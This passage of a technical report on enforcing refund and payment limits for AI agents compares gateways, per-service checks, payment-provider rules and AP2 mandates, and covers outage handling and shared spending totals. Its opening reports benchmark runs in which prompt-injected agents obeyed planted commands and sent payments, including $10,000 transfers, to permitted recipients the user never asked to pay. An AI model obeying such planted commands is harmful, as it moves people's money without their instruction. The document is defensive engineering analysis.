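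That zero covers only payments to the attacker's account and other goals the benchmark scores. The gateway's rules allowed transfers to anyone the user had named or had dealt with before. In eight of the 288 runs, the agent followed a planted command but sent the money to someone in the account's history. When the researchers replaced the Gemma agent with Llama, this happened in 11 of 140 runs. Those payments totaled $41,250, including four transfers of $10,000 in a task where the user had only asked a question.

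The banking rules set no limit on amounts. A $5,000 limit, per payment or per day, would have stopped all four large transfers. The smaller ones might still have gone through, because each was small and went to an acceptable recipient. To block them, the gateway would need a record of which payments the user had requested.

Rules about recipients also stop legitimate work. With no attack, the banking agent completed 70.8% of its tasks with the gateway and 79.2% without it, though with only 16 tasks the difference could be chance. In AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack, completion fell from 90.5% to 14.3% with the gateway. Slack agents often have to post to a channel or open a link that they found in someone's message, and the gateway could not distinguish this from obeying an attacker.

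FORGE showed a similar trade-off across all four of AgentDojo's task sets. Its rules on where an action's details came from cut the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 14.1% to 0.9%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. A refund agent is probably closer to the banking case, because the shop's records already show which card a customer used. The drop in task completion would be larger for an agent that pays new suppliers using the details on their invoices.

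### How long a decision takes

Checking a call against fixed rules takes almost no time. The NOMOS gateway averaged 3 microseconds per decision over 1,801 recorded calls. This covers only the decision itself, so a gateway on another machine would add network delay.

FORGE is slower because it must also update its record of earlier events. With 32 agents running at once, the median wait was 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's software. FORGE reached about 24,000 decisions per second in a replay of recorded requests. The average airline conversation took 70.7 seconds with FORGE and 67.1 without it, while retail conversations took about the same time either way.

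A second language model is a much slower checker than a rule-based gateway. Yu and colleagues built one from the published description of PolicyGuard, a system in which a model reads the whole conversation before each change to the records. Airline conversations averaged 37.1 seconds with this checker, 74% longer than the 21.3 seconds with the rule-based gateway. The checker also made 347 extra model calls in 250 conversations, which would cost money on a paid service.

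The model-based checker took longer than the rules without clearly improving task success, as the difference was within the range of chance. When the researchers switched the checker to a model running on their own machines, the agent succeeded in all five runs on 16% of the tasks, compared with 32% with the rules. A model-based checker could still be useful for clauses that no rule can settle, such as whether the agent described a change properly before asking for a "yes".

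### From benchmark to shop

The measured benefit depends heavily on how often a benchmark's simulated customers ask for something forbidden, which its designers decide. When Reddy and colleagues looked only at eight airline tasks chosen for their many violations, the same checks produced a gain of 30 percentage points instead of 12.4. A shop would have to measure how often its own customers make such requests, for example by running its rules in log-only mode. Simulated customers also have no money at stake, while a real fraudster can learn from each refusal and try again with a more convincing story.

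The evidence comes from very few kinds of business. Reddy and colleagues could not find a suitable second benchmark on which to repeat their airline result. The closest candidate was WorkBench, a set of office tasks. Its tools were permissive, but its tasks rarely gave the agent a reason to break a rule. Much of the case for gateways therefore rests on two τ²-bench policies, and only one of them shows a clear gain in completed tasks.

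The researchers also knew the tests when they prepared their rules. Reddy and colleagues wrote their checks from the airline's policy and evaluated them on the same 50 tasks. Their replication only repeated those tasks in new runs. AgentDojo comes without a written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for each set of tasks and revised the banking policy after seeing it block legitimate payments. A shop would also revise its rules after a trial period, but its customers would then make requests nobody had seen. In a fairer test, researchers would settle the rules before trying them on new tasks.

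Of these trials, only Skilder's centred on a dollar limit for refunds, and it saw only one attempt to exceed that limit. None of the main results concerns a running total or a person who approves held requests. The trials also scored each task separately, so they do not show how well a gateway keeps a shared daily total across many conversations.

Data from live use would fill some of these gaps. Skilder's researchers list measurements from customers' installations as future work. Palumbo and colleagues tried FORGE with two widely used products, the personal assistant OpenClaw and the coding assistant Copilot Chat, where it controlled what agents shared with each other and made them run security scans before publishing code. For refunds, the most useful figures would be how often agents ask for more than the limit, how many of those requests reviewers approve, and how much money the shop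 loses on refunds below it.

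## One central gateway or checks in many places

In the trials, the check sat between the agent and its tools. A shop can also check a refund later, before the money reaches the customer's card, and it can give a purchasing agent a payment credential with a spending limit. The check's location affects which facts it can use and what happens when it fails.

### Five places for the check

A central gateway such as AgentCore keeps the shop's rules in one place, but it needs an interceptor to supply facts from the order records.

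With local enforcement, the shop still writes its rules centrally but runs a copy of the check beside each service. The copy may be a library (code inside the service's own program) or a companion process on the same machine. Google Cloud does this on a larger scale. Its Service Control program checks whether each API request is authorized and within the customer's quota, the amount of use Google allows. Google runs Service Control separately in each region, and each region reads the rules from its own database, which receives changes from the rest of the world almost instantly. This description comes from a Google incident report that a customer reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

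The service that owns the records can also make the check. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, assigns this check to the seller. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the seller signs a checkout listing the purchase and sends it to the buyer's agent. When the agent returns to pay, the seller compares a hash of that checkout with the hash in the agent's authorization. If someone has changed a price in between, the hashes differ and the seller refuses the order. The seller must run this check in deterministic code, even if a language model handles its conversations.

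Payment providers offer a fourth place for checks. Stripe's approval rules, described earlier, apply to refunds from any program that uses the shop's account. The rules do not cover store credit that the shop records in its own database, or a replacement coffee machine.

The credential an agent pays with can carry a limit. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a signed authorization that can restrict the amount of a purchase. The parties that process the payment check this authorization, so the limit applies outside the buyer's systems.

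The table compares the five places.

| | Central gateway | Local copies of central rules | Service that owns the records | Payment provider | Credential or mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Tools routed through it | Services with a copy installed | Its own records, by any route | Payments through that provider | Payments with that credential |
| Consistency | One set of rules | Copies may differ during an update | Each service has its own rules | One set per account | Fixed when someone signs or issues it |
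| Current records | Needs a look-up | Depends on the service | Direct access | Its own payments only | The purchase, plus any count of past spending |
| Added delay | A network trip | Very little | Very little | Very little | Signature and limit checks |
| Audit | One log | Many logs to collect | One log per service | The provider's log | Signed receipts or payment records |
| Who owns the rules | A central team | A central team | The service's team | The account's administrators | Whoever sets the limit |
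| Reach of one bad rule | Every tool behind it | Every copy that receives it | One service | Every matching payment | One credential |

Any design that relies on each service's programmers to add checks can leave some services unchecked. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public code repositories of MCP servers and related connection software for four kinds of safeguard against runaway model costs. Only 71 visibly contained any of them, and none had all four. This is only indirect evidence about safeguards against wrong refunds, but a shop should not assume that a vendor's tool comes with limits.

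When records change quickly, the service that owns them can enforce a limit more reliably than a gateway can. Suppose two agents each try to refund $400 on a $620 order. A gateway might look up the order twice, find no earlier refund either time and allow both, while the order service can set aside the first $400 before it checks the second request. The order service also catches a duplicate that an employee's script sends without using the gateway.

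### The arguments on each side

AWS argues for a single checkpoint outside the agent and its tools, because an auditor can verify it without reading the application's code. Keeping the rules together also lets software check them for conflicts. In one AWS example, a rule permits Gold members to receive refunds below $100, while another forbids refunds below $500 to Gold and Platinum members. The second rule overrides the first, so Gold members get no refunds. AWS's analysis can find this conflict because both rules are in the same set. If one rule were in the membership service's code and the other in the refund service's, each would look reasonable to the programmers who maintained it.

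*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* argues that splitting work among specialist agents scatters the audit log and makes failures harder to trace. It also argues that without enforcement outside the models, only a prompt restrains each specialist. The paper comes from researchers at Skilder, which sells such a gateway. Its argument is a good one against relying on several prompts, but not against deterministic checks in several services.

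AP2 treats an agent as a potential attacker, so it requires the seller, the supplier of the payment credential and the payment processor to each verify their part of the purchase. This suits transactions between companies, since a card company is unlikely to trust a gateway that belongs to the buyer. The argument for separate checks is weaker inside one shop, because the same managers control all the services.

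The other main argument for spreading out the checks is reliability. AWS's *Availability with dependencies*, written for people who design large systems, recommends relying on fewer components because each one can fail. A gateway that every refund must pass through adds another component that can fail.

These arguments mostly concern different rules. A refund limit of "no more than the customer paid" depends on one order, and the order service has the best information about it. A limit of "no more than $5,000 a day in refunds, store credit and discounts" involves three services, none of which can enforce it alone. A shop with both rules has reason to use both kinds of check.

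### What another component does to availability

Availability is the share of time that a service works. Suppose the gateway and the refund tool each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. A refund needs both, so its availability is the product of the two:

0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001

That is about 99.8%. In a 30-day month, the time when refunds do not work rises from about 43 minutes to 86.

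| Arrangement | Availability of refunds | Downtime in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Refund tool alone (99.9%) | 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| Refund tool and a 99.9% gateway | 99.8% | 86 minutes |
| Refund tool and a 99.99% gateway | 99.89% | 48 minutes |
| Refund tool and two 99.9% gateways, either of which is enough | 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| Refund tool, gateway, separate policy engine and separate record service (99.9% each) | 99.6% | 173 minutes |

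AWS considers this calculation useful only for a rough estimate. The percentages that suppliers publish are usually targets or contractual promises, and services often exceed them. AWS says a system built on two or three services with published figures of 99.99% can itself reach 99.99% or more.

The calculation also assumes independent failures. If a power cut stops the gateway and the refund tool together, their downtimes overlap and the total is less than 86 minutes. Shared failures make the second of the two interchangeable gateways less useful, because it may be down when the first fails.

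A backup can also fail under the extra load. Google Cloud (2026) describes a power failure on 20 October 2026 in one zone of its europe-west2 region in the UK. Customers' systems switched to neighbouring zones as planned, but the sudden demand used up the capacity there. Some services also depended on components in the failed zone, which spread the disruption.

AWS calls a dependency hard if a system cannot work without it, and soft if the system can tolerate its absence for a while. The shop chooses which kind its gateway is by setting how it fails. If the gateway fails closed, refunds stop whenever it cannot return a decision, so it is a hard dependency. If it fails open, it is a soft dependency, and refunds continue without the check. Refund availability then returns to about 99.9%, but the $500 limit does not apply for about 43 minutes a month.

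### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

On 29 May 2025, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. It released the code region by region, which should have limited the damage from any fault. But the faulty code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release.

On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. Google first described it as an invalid automated update, according to Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of Google's status messages. The system copied the change worldwide within seconds. The new code could not handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed in every region. Each time it restarted, it read the same data and crashed again.

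Service Control checks every outside request to Google Cloud's APIs, so many of those requests failed. The affected products included Gmail, cloud storage and the system that manages customers' permissions. Virtual machines and data streams that were already running carried on. Ventrata, which used Google Cloud for its checkout, warned that some orders and payments might not complete.

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The new check had an off switch, which they had applied everywhere within 40 minutes. In the large us-central1 region, however, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database. The copies should have waited for random, increasing lengths of time before retrying, but Google had not programmed them to. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Customers got no official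 notice for about an hour because the outage had also disabled the service that publishes notices.

Each region had its own copy of Google's checking program and database, but the outage still spread everywhere because every copy received the same bad data. Running checks locally protects a shop from a broken server or network connection, but a faulty rule can still stop every refund if the shop sends it to every copy at once.

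Google said it would spread such data more gradually, even when the business wants changes to take effect everywhere almost immediately. The shop could likewise apply a new refund rule to one agent or region before the others. It should also send test requests that trigger the rule, because Google released its code gradually but missed the fault for lack of such a request. An emergency cut in the limit may need to take effect everywhere at once. If agents are paying false claims, a day's delay could cost more than a mistake in the new rule.

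A smaller incident on 27 February 2026 had a similar cause. According to Google Cloud, a configuration change disrupted a safety filter that all its Gemini language models share. Customers had more errors than usual for 1 hour and 58 minutes, until engineers restored the old configuration and added capacity. Automated monitoring alerted them 17 minutes after the errors began. A shop whose agent used one of these models could have had trouble issuing refunds even if its own gateway was working.

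After the 2025 outage, Google also said that it would separate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that one failed check would no longer block requests. This is sensible for a quota check, because if it fails for 40 minutes, some customers may use more computing capacity than they should, but most can keep working. However, ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) explains that Service Control also decides whether callers have permission. If a permission check failed open, a stranger might be able to read a customer's files. Google's report does not list which checks will fail open.

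### When to fail closed

For each type of action, the shop has to choose between failing open and failing closed by comparing the harm from waiting with the harm from a wrong action. It should record these choices in advance, because an employee dealing with an outage will be under pressure to switch off whatever is blocking customers.

| Action | If the gateway cannot decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
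| Pay a refund or a supplier | Refuse, or store the request | A short delay costs little, and the money may be hard to recover |
| Change the bank account for future payments | Refuse | One wrong change can misdirect many payments |
| Delete customer records | Refuse | The shop may be unable to restore them |
| Raise an agent's limit | Refuse | The change affects every later request |
| Freeze an account after a report of theft | Allow | A thief benefits from delay, and an employee can unfreeze it |
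| Stop a parcel going to a suspicious address | Allow | The van may leave, and the shop can send the parcel later |

For refunds, failing closed does very little harm. If the shop receives 100 refund requests spread evenly over each day, a gateway that is down for 43 minutes a month will delay about three requests a month.

If the gateway failed open, those three refunds would probably be fine too. But the shop couldn't count on there being only three. An attacker who found a way to overload the gateway could switch off the limit whenever they chose and then send hundreds of claims.

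Some actions are urgent and costly to get wrong. An airline's agent may need to rebook a stranded passenger onto an expensive flight that leaves in an hour. If the gateway has failed, refusing could leave the passenger at the airport, while allowing any rebooking could cost the airline a lot. The airline needs employees who can make the booking by a route that doesn't depend on the gateway, using their own logins and limits. The agent must have no access to that route.

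The shop could also allow a small emergency budget. While the gateway is down, the refund service might permit refunds of up to $50 each and $500 in total, and hold the rest for later. The most the shop can lose in an outage is then $500, however long it lasts, provided the service keeps its own reliable count. Once the gateway recovers, the shop has to add these refunds to the day's running total.

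Stored requests need a second check after the outage, as held refunds do. The shop should release them gradually, with random gaps between them, so that they do not overload the gateway the way Service Control's restarts overloaded Google's database.

Google's off switch disabled a faulty check so that requests could go through. A similar switch for the $500 limit would let an employee remove the protection during an incident. The shop should have a separate switch that stops all refunds by agents, and more people should be able to use it than can use a switch that disables a rule.

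### Running totals without a central counter

Many gateways can enforce a limit on the size of a single refund, because each one compares the refund with the same fixed number. A limit on total refunds is harder to enforce in many places, because each refund reduces what is left everywhere else. Suppose a larger version of the shop has gateways in five regions and wants a shared limit of $5,000 a day. It could use one central counter and the reservation procedure described earlier, but then a region that loses contact with the counter can't issue refunds.

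The simplest alternative is to divide the allowance. Each region gets $1,000 a day and counts only its own refunds. Together, the regions can never refund more than $5,000 a day, even if they lose contact for the whole day.

But this arrangement can refuse a refund while plenty of money remains. Suppose an employee approves the $1,200 refund for the coffee machine first thing in the morning, when the full $5,000 is still available. The gateway has to refuse it because no region has more than $1,000.

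Regions could lend each other allowance. If one region needs $200 more, a second region subtracts $200 from its own allowance before the first adds it. If the message between them gets lost, that $200 is unusable for the day, but nobody can spend it twice. The first region has to wait if it cannot reach any of the others.

The shop could also keep part of the allowance in a central counter. For example, each region might have $600 for routine refunds, and the central counter might hold the other $2,000 for larger ones. Most refunds would then go through even if the central counter was down, and the $1,200 refund would normally succeed.

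Another option is to give each region a copy of the full total and have the regions exchange updates. No region runs out of allowance while another has plenty, but the copies lag slightly behind the true total. Suppose five regions share a $5,000 limit, they have spent $4,500, and every copy is correct. Each region then approves a $500 refund within a few seconds, before the others' updates arrive, because its copy still shows $500 left. The true total rises to $7,000, which is $2,000 over the limit.

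In general, the overspending can be as large as the amount that other regions approve before their updates arrive. If each of *n* regions uses up the same remaining allowance *T* − *S*, the total goes over the limit by:

(*n* − 1) × (*T* − *S*)

Here *T* is the limit and *S* is the last total that every region received. The possible excess is much larger early in the day. With five regions and nothing spent, it is $20,000, although the agents would have to issue refunds very quickly to reach that before any updates arrived.

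A safety margin can prevent this if the shop also limits how fast each region can spend. Suppose each region may issue at most one refund of up to $500 a minute, and updates always arrive within a minute. When one region makes a decision, its copy may be missing up to $2,000 that the other four have approved. If every region stops at $3,000, the true total cannot exceed $5,000. However, up to $2,000 of the allowance may go unused, and the guarantee fails if an update takes longer than a minute.

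Even an accurate reading can be out of date by the time a program acts on it. The payments platform Dakota lets software check how much of a budget remains, but its documentation describes the answer as "ADVISORY, not a reservation". Another payment may use the money first, so the platform checks the budget again when it receives the software's payment. A shop's agent could use such a reading to avoid pointless requests and still leave the decision to the counter.

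Most shops don't need to divide the total, because one database can easily count a few hundred refunds a day and a short wait when it fails does little harm. Dividing the total makes more sense for a firm with very heavy traffic, or one whose branches must keep working when they lose their connection.

### Limits inside a payment credential

An agent that buys things deals with other companies, which do not share its owner's gateway. A payment mandate lets the owner's limits travel with the purchase. Suppose the shop wants an agent to buy replacement coffee machines without asking an employee each time. Under AP2, the process works roughly like this:

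1. An employee reviews the limits on a trusted screen that no language model controls, then signs an "open" mandate. It contains the limits and a public key that identifies the agent.
2. The agent finds a machine, and the seller sends it a signed checkout.
3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that particular checkout. A hash ties the two together.
4. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the signatures and compares the purchase with the employee's limits. If everything matches, it releases a payment credential.
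5. The seller checks the order against the checkout it created, and its payment processor confirms that the credential belongs to this purchase.

The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who asks an agent to buy two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 as soon as they go on sale. The buyer doesn't have to be present when the agent pays, because the conditions they signed replace a final confirmation.

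A mandate can set minimum and maximum amounts, such as $10 to $100.50, and the payment must be in the same currency. According to AP2, a mandate can also restrict the agent to certain sellers or means of payment. The credential provider can check a maximum using only the mandate and the proposed purchase, so it needs no connection to the shop.

AP2 states that checking a total budget for several purchases requires tracking everything already spent under the mandate. The mandate's signature protects a $5,000 budget from changes, but it cannot record that the agent has already spent $3,000. Someone has to keep a running total, and if two companies each counted only their own payments, the agent could spend the budget twice.

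AP2 also forbids a shopping agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection of the earlier attempt, so that one mandate can't pay for several purchases. But this rule applies to the agent's own software, which AP2 says may be an attacker, so the companies that check mandates should also look for repeated use.

Stripe offers a simpler credential called a shared payment token. Each token has a maximum amount and an expiry time and works only for a particular seller, according to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*. The agent can cancel it at any time. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* shows that the token's record also contains the amount already charged. Stripe applies the limits when the seller uses the token. The billing service Lago does not check them in advance and treats a rejection as an ordinary failed payment, according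 to Lago's *Shared payment tokens*.

The token mainly protects the buyer from the seller. In Stripe's description, the agent sets the token's maximum to match the purchase price. A seller who tries to charge $1,500 for a $1,200 machine will fail, but if the agent decides to buy a $5,000 machine, it can create a token for $5,000. The token limits the agent only if ordinary software outside the model sets the maximum, using a figure from the owner. In AP2, the owner fixes the maximum by signing the open mandate.

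Limits in the credential can also prevent disputes over who bears a loss. According to a legal article on Mondaq, under US rules on electronic transfers, a consumer who gives an agent their payment credentials has presumably authorised its payments, even if the agent ignores their instructions. The consumer may then have to try to recover the loss from the company that provided the agent. A credential that fails above $500 avoids that dispute for larger payments. Visa requires providers of agent payments to enforce controls that match what the user delegated, according to the same article.

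Mandates and tokens limit what a buyer pays, so they don't restrain a support agent that issues refunds. Stripe processes later refunds on a token purchase in the usual way, so the shop still needs its own check on the coffee machine refund.

### Combining the checks

A combined design puts each rule where the necessary facts are. For the shop, it might look like this:

| Rule | Where the shop enforces it | Why there |
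|---|---|---|
| Refund no more than the customer paid, less earlier refunds | Refund service | It has the current records and covers every route |
| Refund only the original payment method | Refund service | The order record contains the payment method |
| Require approval for refunds above $500 by agents | Gateway | The rule depends on who is asking |
| Limit refunds, store credit and discounts to $5,000 a day in total | Gateway and its shared counter | The total covers several services |
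| Block agents' refunds above $2,000 | Payment provider | It still works if an agent gets round the gateway |

The shop already needs the refund service and the payment provider to pay a refund, so using them for checks adds no new dependencies. Only the gateway and its counter reduce availability. When they fail, the refund service still enforces its own conditions, so a small emergency budget is safer. A manipulated agent might get $50 for a customer who was owed nothing, but it could not refund more than the customer had paid.

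The layers also limit some of the damage from a bad rule. If someone adds a Cedar rule to the gateway that permits refunds of any size, a customer who paid $60 for a kettle still cannot get $450, because the refund service rejects refunds above the price paid. But the $1,200 refund for the coffee machine would go through without approval, since it is within the price paid and below the provider's $2,000 limit.

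Every layer can refuse a refund, so the strictest limit applies. If the shop copies its $500 limit into both the gateway and the refund service, then raises only the gateway's copy to $600, a $550 refund will pass the gateway and fail at the refund service. The agent may then tell the customer that the payment went wrong. The shop can avoid this by keeping each limit in one place and setting any backstop well above it. If the gateway has already held a refund for approval, a Stripe rule requiring approval above $500 would make employees approve the same refund twice.

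The shop has to decide who may change each layer. The refund service's programmers can maintain the conditions on orders, while managers set the approval limit and the daily total. By default, Stripe, the payment provider, lets only administrators change approval rules. The shop can also require a second person to approve changes to the rules, so that no administrator can remove the $2,000 block alone.

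When several layers run checks, an auditor has to search several logs to find out what happened to a single refund. Each log entry should therefore include the refund's permanent ID, and each refusal should include the name of the layer it came from.

The shop should test each layer on its own. If it tests only through the gateway, the gateway will stop most bad requests before they reach the refund service, and a broken check there could go unnoticed for months. In a test system, an engineer can send the $450 kettle refund straight to the refund service, then use the agent's key to send a $2,500 refund to the payment provider, and confirm that both fail.
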